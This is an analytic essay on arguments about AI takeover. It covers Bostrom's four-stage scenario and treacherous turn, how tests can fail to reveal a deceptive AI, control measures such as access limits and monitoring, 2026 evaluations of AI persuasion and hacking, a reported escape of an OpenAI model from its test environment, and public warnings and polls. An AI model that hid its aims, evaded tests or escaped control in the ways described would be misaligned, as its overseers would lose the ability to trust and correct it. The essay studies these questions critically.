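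Bostrom describes the takeover in four stages. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. It then becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and an intelligence explosion follows. In the third stage, it prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and escapes from its makers if it has to. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps by killing people at the outset so that nobody can interfere. As an example, he imagines a worldwide swarm of microscopic factories suddenly releasing nerve gas or tiny missiles. He expects a superintelligence to think of something better, so his argument doesn't depend on readers finding this example plausible, though nobody can check a plan that only a superintelligence could devise.

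### Good behaviour as a strategy

The third stage depends on what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. A weak AI with hostile aims does better to cooperate until it is strong enough to win, because its makers would change it or switch it off if it revealed those aims. Its makers would see its behavior improve as it became more capable, and would trust it more.

Passing tests is evidence of an AI's honesty only if a deceptive AI would sometimes fail them. Suppose inspectors think an AI is as likely to be deceptive as honest, and an honest one passes every test. If a deceptive AI fails one test in ten, then 20 clean results reduce the chance that the AI is deceptive from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent, and 50 reduce it to about half a per cent. If a deceptive AI never fails, the chance stays at 50 per cent however many tests the AI passes.

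Researchers have already caught AI models deceiving people, so at least some current models make mistakes that reveal their deception. These cases cannot show that all deceptive models do, because nobody would have noticed the ones that made no such mistakes. The calculation also suggests looking for evidence that the AI cannot easily fake. Inspectors can study the numbers inside a model as well as its answers, while an employer has no similar way to check a dishonest employee. How much this helps depends on how well researchers can interpret those numbers.

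### The cat, the emus and the roommate

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power. He argues that the much greater growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

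Cegłowski makes the same objection using examples of animals that defeat cleverer opponents. He says that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, however much he knew about cats, and that an AI on a server would likewise only be able to talk. He adds that Australian soldiers with machine guns fought emus in the 1930s and lost because the birds scattered and avoided battle.

Both stories describe a single encounter accurately but are misleading about the longer run. A cat may win the struggle over the carrier, but people decide where it lives, what it eats and whether it has kittens. The emus beat the machine-gunners in 1932, but two years later people killed more than 57,000 of them in six months under a bounty scheme. Intelligence gave people several methods and the time to try them. The stories show that a cleverer side can fail at first, which would matter a great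 deal if people noticed the AI's first attempt and could still switch it off.

Cegłowski's third counterexample is a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around smoking and playing *World of Warcraft*. An AI might be just as idle. This is a fair challenge to instrumental convergence, because someone whose wishes are easy to satisfy has little use for more resources. But companies build AI agents to get work done, and they would soon replace an agent that did nothing with one that tried harder.

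### Limiting power instead of intelligence

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a policy on the objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their remote ancestors, but knowledge and tools give them far more power. An AI could therefore become very capable without becoming powerful, as long as people don't give it power.

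Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route to disaster into two steps. Growing capability gives an AI power, and growing power leads to a loss of human control. Bostrom's side doubts that anyone can prevent the first step, so it tries to make sure that a powerful AI would want the right things. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step with methods that engineers already use. They would give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor it as it works, stop it automatically when it crosses a limit, and make sure people can reverse what it does.

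Narayanan and Kapoor also think the paperclip story ignores how organisations adopt technology. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ran red lights or robbed the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory. This argument works well against the clumsy, literal genie, but much less well against a treacherous turn, because an AI biding its time would behave well while fetching the paperclips. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of other AI.

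The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from a group that expects much faster progress. The group argues that people already use AI in important decisions without waiting for institutions to approve it. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It thinks the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that cautious hospitals with formal approval procedures are a poor guide to that speed.

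A doctor who asks a chatbot for advice has not given up control, since the doctor can ignore it. But the example shows how an AI could acquire power without superpowers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people in charge because badly controlled AI is bad for business. This incentive works when a failure is visible and hurts the company, as with self-driving cars. They admit it has worked poorly for social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product. It would also fail with an AI that performed well for years, because each good year would give its owners a commercial reason to supervise it less.

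Narayanan and Kapoor further argue that no AI will be meaningfully more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They concede that chess is an exception, because a human partner can hardly improve on the computer's moves, but they expect few other fields to become like it. In any field that did, people could keep the final say only by accepting worse decisions, and competitors who deferred to the machine would beat them.

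On security, the AI Futures Project borrows a joke about Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A good password stops ordinary criminals, but nothing an ordinary person does will stop Mossad. Intelligence agencies facing such opponents therefore worry about their own staff's loyalty as well as their locks. The comparison explains why limits on access might fail against a vastly superior AI, though it assumes that such an AI will exist. For systems near human level, the two sides mostly agree that limits on access are worth having.

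### Rivals and defenders

A takeover by one AI also requires that no other AI can stop it. Bostrom calls a sufficient lead a decisive strategic advantage. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, doubts that one project could get so far ahead. He argues that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it", and innovations come from many places at once. Defenders would also have AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that they can use it to search their own systems for weaknesses before attackers do, and that Google already does this with open-source software.

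Whether a lead is decisive depends on how fast AI is improving. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reports a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On hacking tasks, models that anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. AISI had estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the leading models can complete tasks about two or three times as long as the followers can, which is far from a decisive advantage. If that length doubled every week instead, a four-month lead would amount to 17 doublings, or a factor of more than 100,000. The objection from competition is therefore strong if progress stays near its present pace, but much weaker in a fast takeoff.

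Rival AIs could also prevent one another from taking control without protecting people. Human nations have kept each other from ruling the world for centuries, but gorillas have not benefited. Competing AIs would help people only if at least some of them sided with people and were strong enough to affect the outcome.

### Persuasion in 2026

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They wrote that trained humans are already close to the limit in persuasion. The AI Futures Project replied that there is no reason to put the limit at the human level, since exceptional people tend to have their records broken by others.

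*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes researchers from AISI and Oxford, reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders. The experiments involved 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 written conversations. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, who could win £1,000 bonuses. AI shifted people's opinions by about 14 percentage points compared with a conversation on another subject, 6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, did not close the gap.

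The AI won mainly through speed and volume. It replied within a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, coached debaters tied with it. This supports Bostrom's point that a digital mind gains from speed alone. It gives less support to the idea of an AI that understands people so well that it can talk them into anything.

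In another experiment, with real money, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers by about 7. Giving a few pence to charity is hardly acting against one's own interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor had raised the same objection to an earlier test that used a £20 bonus. The result therefore doesn't contradict their narrow prediction, but their broader claim that trained people are near the limit of persuasion now looks wrong, at least for written conversation with strangers.

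Most of the effect faded. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. An AI that needed a whole population on its side would have to keep talking to people, who may not sit through a 14-minute conversation outside a paid study. Fading would matter much less to an AI that only needed an engineer to make a single bad decision.

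Copying makes up for some of these limits. The typical canvasser in the study had held about 10,000 conversations in a career. According to the AI Futures Project, ChatGPT was already having a few hundred million a day in 2025, equal to tens of thousands of such careers. Copies of one model could also work together without the bargaining and betrayal that trouble human conspiracies, if they really shared the same aims.

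Even so, persuasion would be a difficult superpower for one AI to keep to itself. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes research with nearly 77,000 British participants, in which a model's size was not the main factor in its persuasiveness. The researchers were able to train very small, freely available models to persuade as well as the largest commercial ones. This is bad for elections, but it also means any AI trying to win people over would have many competitors.

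### Hacking in 2026

AISI tests hacking ability on simulated company networks. In May 2026, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both networks then in use, though it failed in many attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, with stronger protection and no deliberate way in. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it the first time AISI used it. They worked without human help and carried out original security research, which AISI had not seen models do before. An older OpenAI model failed every time.

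AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", but the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

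All of this is still far from a superpower in Bostrom's sense, which would require beating all the world's defenders combined, many of whom use the same models. To take over, an AI would also have to keep its access to the systems it had broken into while people tried to remove it, and then use that access to gain lasting control over armies, factories and governments. No test comes close to measuring whether an AI could do that. People also chose the target in AISI's tests, so the results are evidence about the models' abilities but not their aims.

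Escaping is much easier than taking control, because an AI doesn't have to be better than everyone else combined to defeat one company's security. In July 2026, an OpenAI model got past at least some such security barriers when it broke out of its test environment and into another company, which is worrying evidence for this part of Bostrom's story. What an escaped AI could do next would depend on whether it could find computers to run on, pay for them and stay hidden. The company that built it would still have the original and a strong reason to hunt for the copy.

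### From a philosophy book to the technology companies

Miles Brundage reviewed the book in 2015 as a researcher at Arizona State University. He thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people can ignore the risks of superintelligence for now, and called the book by far the best work on the subject. He also complained that many newspaper critics missed the point by listing the weaknesses of existing AI, when Bostrom had argued that safety research should start early even if superintelligence was decades away.

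Brundage was less convinced that one AI could quickly outstrip everyone else. Besides Hanson, he cited Katja Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds up its progress, which casts doubt on the growth ratio Bostrom used to argue for an intelligence explosion. Yoshua Bengio suggested that intelligence might run into a wall of complexity, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains. Brundage also found the policy chapters thin. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which is hard to disagree with, but he gives little guidance on how to tell them apart. Brundage's verdict seems right, because Bostrom made a much stronger case for research than for any particular forecast.

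The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traces Bostrom's ideas to the 1990s, when he joined the transhumanists, a small and quarrelsome movement that expected technology to transform human biology. Two decades later, people who ran technology companies were reading his comparison of humanity to "small children playing with a bomb." Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended *Superintelligence*, and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, wrote that year that it was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. Brundage later joined OpenAI.

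Cegłowski disliked this success. He thought the six superpowers read like a checklist that ambitious people in Silicon Valley were already working through, and he named Altman as his main example. His evidence is a handful of anecdotes, but the book's argument supports his concern. Anyone who believes that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and who distrusts the other projects, has a reason to get there first. OpenAI's founders gave a milder version of that reason when they announced the organisation in December 2015. They wrote that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

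## Warnings by famous people, from Musk's "demon" to the extinction statement of 2023

Elon Musk had been worried about AI for months before he compared it to a demon. An early reader of Bostrom's book, he recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another message, he hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* quotes both messages. By October he had also joined the advisory board of the Cambridge research centre CSER, which recalled that he had explained his investment in the AI company Vicarious as a way to keep an eye on the risks.

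### The question at MIT

Musk made the "demon" remark on 24 October 2014, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. According to a Mashable report quoted in *Elon Musk interviewed at MIT AeroAstro Centennial event* (Payne, 2014), most of the audience's questions were about space travel. But one person asked whether Musk planned to enter the field of AI, what he thought of it in general, and whether it was close to being ready for wide use.

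The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* prints a transcript of Musk's answer. He ignored the question about his plans and said people should be very careful with AI, which he guessed was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity. He was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some regulatory oversight, maybe national and international, "just to make sure that we don't do something very foolish". He then compared AI research to a man with a pentagram summoning a demon. The questioner joked that there would be no HAL 9000 going to Mars, and Musk replied that HAL was like a puppy dog compared with what might come.

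Musk hedged nearly everything he said before the demon remark, with "if I had to guess", "probably", "inclined" and "maybe". He did not hedge the remark itself, so anyone who quoted only that line made him sound more certain than he had been.

### What the headlines kept

Of eight news reports from the time on Musk's remarks, five mentioned the demon in the headline and none mentioned regulation there. The five were The Daily Dot's report, The Independent's, which the Oxford Martin School reposted, Salon's *We’re summoning the demon* (2014), Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against ‘summoning the demon’ of AI*, and Kedmey's article for Time (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Of the remaining three, Live Science's *Elon Musk* led with the "biggest existential threat", The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* led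 with a question Musk had not been asked, and Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage* focused on how he looked afterwards.

The articles were better than their headlines, since seven of the eight mentioned Musk's call for oversight. The Independent left it out, skipping from his remark about the threat to the one about the demon. But some of the others changed what he had said. Salon turned "some regulatory oversight" into "strict regulations". Digital Trends wrote that Musk wanted oversight to stop machines "from enslaving humanity", when he had wanted it to stop people from being foolish. That turns a story about an overconfident summoner into one about malicious machines, which is much closer to *The Terminator*.

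Later retellings can leave out more of what Musk said. Afifi-Sabet, in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*, a "quote of the day" article for TechRadar, omits Musk's sentence about oversight and takes him to mean that any attempt to control such an AI would be futile. That sentence shows that Musk thought people could still avoid the mistake, although the pentagram story on its own does suggest Afifi-Sabet's reading.

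### Hawking and Gates

Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates also warned about AI within a year of Musk's remark, but the three men made different arguments. Hawking's warning came first, in a May 2014 Independent article he wrote with Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They wrote that people would surely prepare if a superior alien civilisation announced it would arrive in a few decades, but were doing little to prepare for AI.

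The comparison is a good argument for preparing early, because nobody would need to know whether the aliens were hostile before getting ready. But it is misleading about the choices people have, because superintelligence, unlike the aliens, will arrive only if somebody builds it.

In December 2014 the BBC asked Hawking about the new software he used to communicate, which predicted the words he wanted. He said existing, primitive AI had proved very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said such an AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and humans could not compete because biological evolution is slow. This is Good's intelligence explosion, and like Good, Hawking did not explain why each redesign would come faster than the last. He also did not say why the AI's aims would be bad.

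Gates said in a Reddit Q&A in January 2015 that he shared Musk's concern about superintelligence and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well, but to become intelligent enough to cause concern a few decades later. His warning doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, so someone unconvinced by Hawking's argument could still accept it.

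None of the three was an AI researcher. Their fame got them an audience, but the case for taking the danger seriously depended on arguments that Russell, Bostrom and others had made in more detail.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Some prominent researchers thought the warnings were far too early. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had written in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years.

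Ng's comparison makes a reasonable point about priorities. Nobody lives on Mars, so a researcher who spent a career on its overcrowding would probably be working on the wrong problem. But colonists would have generations to notice overpopulation, whereas the people Ng was answering feared that AI might leave little time between the first clear signs of danger and the danger itself.

Russell later compared the situation instead to working on a plan to move to Mars without considering what people will breathe there. This fits better if companies are trying to build human-level AI, as some were by 2015, including DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. Ng had the stronger case on timing when he spoke, since the AI of 2015 could do very little on its own. Brooks's figure of a few hundred years now looks much too confident, because agents were breaking out of test environments by 2026,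 although none had come close to taking over the world.

### A letter, a donation and a company

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded, published an open letter on AI research. Hawking, Musk and many leading AI researchers signed it. The letter said a lot about the benefits of AI and called for research to make sure that AI systems do what people want. It appeared less than three months after Musk's remark, but Tegmark and Russell, who both worked on it, had already made the case for such research before that remark, in their article with Hawking.

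Musk's own concern about AI had a clearer effect. He gave the institute $10 million that month, and in July it awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, some of it from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Musk would presumably have had this concern even if he hadn't mentioned demons at MIT.

In December 2015 Musk co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others. Altman had proposed the idea that May, according to emails made public during Musk's later lawsuit against the company. He thought people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Fear of AI was one reason for starting a company that later released ChatGPT and intensified the race to develop AI. Whether the warnings sped up AI overall is less clear, because Google's researchers invented the type of neural network that ChatGPT uses, and other companies would probably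 have built something similar, perhaps later.

The European Union's AI Act brought the kind of oversight Musk had asked for, but it entered into force only in August 2024, almost ten years after his remark. It drew heavily on European product safety law, and its drafters did not need a warning like Musk's to think of regulating AI.

### The people building AI join in

Unlike the earlier warnings, many of those in 2023 came from people who had built the technology. On 12 March the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein described conversations with AI developers in the San Francisco area. He thought the best metaphors for their work came from fantasy novels and occult texts, and borrowed the phrase "an act of summoning" from his colleague Ross Douthat. Klein wrote that the developers believe they might summon demons and "are calling anyway".

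Musk's man with the pentagram summons the demon because he is sure he can control it. Klein's developers go ahead even though they doubt they can control what they summon. An outside inspector might help Musk's man by showing him that his holy water does not work, but the developers already suspect that theirs doesn't. If they continue because they expect a rival to do the summoning otherwise, they need an agreement with that rival.

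Ten days after the column appeared, the Future of Life Institute published a letter proposing such an agreement. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no major laboratory announced a pause. Musk signed it even though he had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

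On 1 May, the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. He wrote on Twitter that day that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He had once thought that AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer thought so. His change of mind counts for more than a celebrity's opinion because he understood the technology and had reasons to want his life's work to turn out well. It is still a judgement, and other AI pioneers, such as Yann LeCun, disagreed.

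The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the shortest of these warnings on 30 May. Its single sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

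So many people could sign because the sentence leaves out so much detail. It doesn't give a probability, so a signatory might think extinction has a 1 per cent chance or a 50 per cent chance. It also doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction, so someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus can agree with it while rejecting the takeover story. It contains no specific demands of companies, which made it easier for chief executives to sign than the pause letter.

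The extinction statement had at least one traceable effect. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. Many of the signatories attended the British government's international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November, but the statement was only one of several things that could have led to the summit.

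Musk talked with Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, in London on the evening the summit ended. He wondered how people would find meaning in life with a "magic genie" that could do everything they wanted. The question assumes that the genie understands and obeys its owners, unlike the demon in his earlier remark, so it has little to do with a takeover. xAI announced its first chatbot the same week.

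### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Shortly after the extinction statement, the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes it alongside a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI purely hypothetical. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar complaint in *Scientific American*. Critics point to harms such as biased decisions about loans or jobs, misinformation and fake pornographic images of real people. Some add that talk of extinction suits AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful and distracts from what those products already do.

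Some experts already thought before the 2023 extinction statement that stories about superintelligence might distract the public. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports this concern from interviews in 2022. One expert pointed out that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used experiments with news headlines to test whether such warnings distract individual readers. Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

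Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and in June with 4,800 Americans. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk raised or lowered the ratings, compared with seeing no headlines.

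| What participants rated | Scale | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing an existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines clearly made catastrophe seem more possible. The only sign of distraction is in the last row, a fall of 0.42 points in May. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and it did not reappear in June.

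The published p-value for the June result implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the headlines are unlikely to have lowered the ratings by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. But half of the participants in May were British and everyone in June was American, so the experiments do not rule out that British readers react differently.

The participants also read only five headlines, once, and rated each kind of harm separately, so they did not have to choose between harms, whereas governments often do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites researchers who argue that influential agendas can make documented harms less visible. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes was more careful than the article's title, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

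### What the polls of 2026 asked

Polls in 2026 gave very different impressions of how many Americans fear AI will destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of registered voters for the magazine The Argument, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes one for Politico. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) report two more polls.

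| Reported in | Date | View of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May–June | Likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| The Blaze | September | Will almost certainly destroy humanity, or poses a significant risk of it | 37% |
| Quinnipiac University | September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News | October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

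The last two polls appeared three weeks apart, so the gap between them probably has more to do with wording than with a change in opinion. Someone who thinks AI has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone might well be "somewhat concerned" that it "could potentially" threaten human survival, but would not call the risk high. The Politico figure also rises to 63 per cent if it includes the 26 per cent who saw a moderate risk.

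Agreement with the extinction statement also does not reliably show belief in a takeover. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70 per cent of voters agreed with the statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent did. Neither group had to say how likely they thought extinction was.

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. By November, after Hinton's departure and the extinction statement, YouGov (2023) put the figure at 43 per cent. It was 36 per cent in a late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs described. The surveys differed in size, so small changes may mean little, but the warnings of 2023 did not produce a lasting rise in concern on this question.

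YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern later rose among liberals, from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent. ABC News found a similar gap in October 2026, when 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The public alarm of 2026 may have had some influence on opinion, but so may President Trump, who had called warnings about AI a hoax.

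Few of these questions are about a takeover. AI could help people kill everyone without taking control, and an AI that took control might leave people alive. Quinnipiac asked a more relevant question, whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52 per cent chose humans while 33 per cent chose agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more concern about humans using AI to do harm, though most Americans also worried that AI would act on its own to harm people.

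More familiar dangers came first in other polls too. In the ABC News poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65 per cent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports on a Chapman University survey from the spring, in which AI harming the political process was the third most common fear and AI hurting the economy the seventh. Corrupt officials were first, as usual. Talk of extinction may distract the public from other harms, but not enough to change which harms worry people most.

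For politicians, worry about extinction is a poor guide to how people will vote. In Jain's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not name it as a top issue, and only about 2 per cent both expected extinction and named it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to connect extinction with their lives. The paper tested messages on 1,063 people and recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. That may be good advice for campaigners, but the message that gets the most attention does not necessarily describe the biggest danger.

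### Do metaphors change opinions about AI?

In the American survey by Cheng and colleagues, the metaphors people chose, together with the qualities these implied, accounted for about 21 per cent of the differences in how much people trusted AI and 18 per cent of the differences in their willingness to use it. The researchers did not assign the metaphors, though, so a metaphor may reflect an opinion rather than cause it. Someone may call AI a thief, for example, because they already distrust it.

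In a 2020 experiment, Pranav Khadpe, Ranjay Krishna and colleagues gave participants randomly assigned descriptions of a chatbot that a person was secretly operating. Some were led to expect a toddler, for example, and others a trained professional. After using the chatbot, people who had expected less rated it higher, although its abilities were the same. A metaphor can therefore affect what people think of an AI, and a flattering one can lead them to rate it worse once they have tried it.

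Nobody can try out a superintelligence, so a frightening metaphor for it might last longer than one for a technology people can use, or readers might dismiss it as an exaggeration. Researchers could test the metaphor's effect with Musk's answer at MIT. They could give one group the whole answer and another the same text without the demon, then ask both how likely a takeover is and whether governments should regulate AI.

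## Kevin Kelly's essay and the objection that intelligence is not one quantity

Hawking, Musk and Gates all assume in their warnings that a machine could be more intelligent than people. Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of the technology magazine Wired, thinks the comparison makes no sense. He published his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* in the online magazine Backchannel in April 2017, and it also appears on his blog, The Technium. In it, he disputes that intelligence is a single quantity, an assumption behind the third step of the takeover story.

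### Five assumptions and five counterclaims

The question Kelly gets most often when he gives talks about AI is whether AIs will become so clever that they take all the jobs and resources and humans go extinct. He finds five assumptions in that scenario and says that none of them is based on evidence. He answers with five counterclaims he calls heresies.

| Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim |
|---|---|
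| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| People will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI minds won't be either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how far other materials can imitate human thinking |
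| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most problems | Intelligence is only one of the things that progress needs |

Kelly's points about limits and about the slowness of real experiments resemble others' objections to Good's intelligence explosion. He also argues that one machine can imitate any other's thinking only with unlimited time and memory, and concludes that very humanlike thought would need something like living tissue rather than silicon. He may be right, but an AI could take control without thinking like a person. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, observes that superintelligence could exist even if all five of his counterclaims are true, because it only has to outperform people.

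Kelly also looked for evidence that AI was doubling in power at regular intervals and found none. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human-level AI by 2029, told him that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computing, so ability rises one level at a time. Since then, researchers have measured regular doublings in particular abilities, such as the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete. But each measure covers only one ability, so they don't answer Kelly's main objection.

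Kelly's conclusion is more cautious than his title. He admits that he could be wrong, that somebody might discover a universal measure of intelligence, and that the chance of a runaway AI is above zero. He supports work on giving AI human values. He compares superhuman AI to an asteroid strike, which he thinks deserves some preparation but should not determine how people plan their cities.

### The line from animals to geniuses

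Kelly's main target is a graph in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that shows intelligence as a single line, running from animals through the village idiot to Einstein, with plenty of room beyond. Kelly compares this to measuring the loudness of a sound in decibels. He argues that this view makes it easy to imagine turning intelligence up to a roar, far above the human level.

Bostrom puts the village idiot and Einstein close together on his line to suggest that they differ very little compared with how much either differs from an animal. An AI that reached the idiot's level would then have only a short way to go to pass Einstein. This argument for a fast takeoff works only if minds can be ranked and the distances between them compared, and if Kelly is right, neither is possible.

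Kelly thinks the line repeats an old mistake about evolution, which people used to picture as a ladder from fish to reptiles to mammals to humans. He prefers a circular chart by the biologist David Hillis, in which life begins at the centre and every living species sits on the rim. The lineages of bacteria, cockroaches and humans have all survived for about three billion years, so Kelly calls them equally evolved. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the age of a lineage doesn't show what its living members can do. A chemist and a bacterium, for example, have equally long lines of ancestors, but only the chemist can design an antibiotic.

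Kelly's examples from animal behaviour are better evidence. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale. A squirrel, though dim in most other ways, can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. An essay in The New Atlantis that sides with Kelly adds that dogs read human voices and gestures in ways that chimpanzees cannot, while crows use tools and dogs don't. It concludes that asking which animal is the most intelligent is nearly meaningless.

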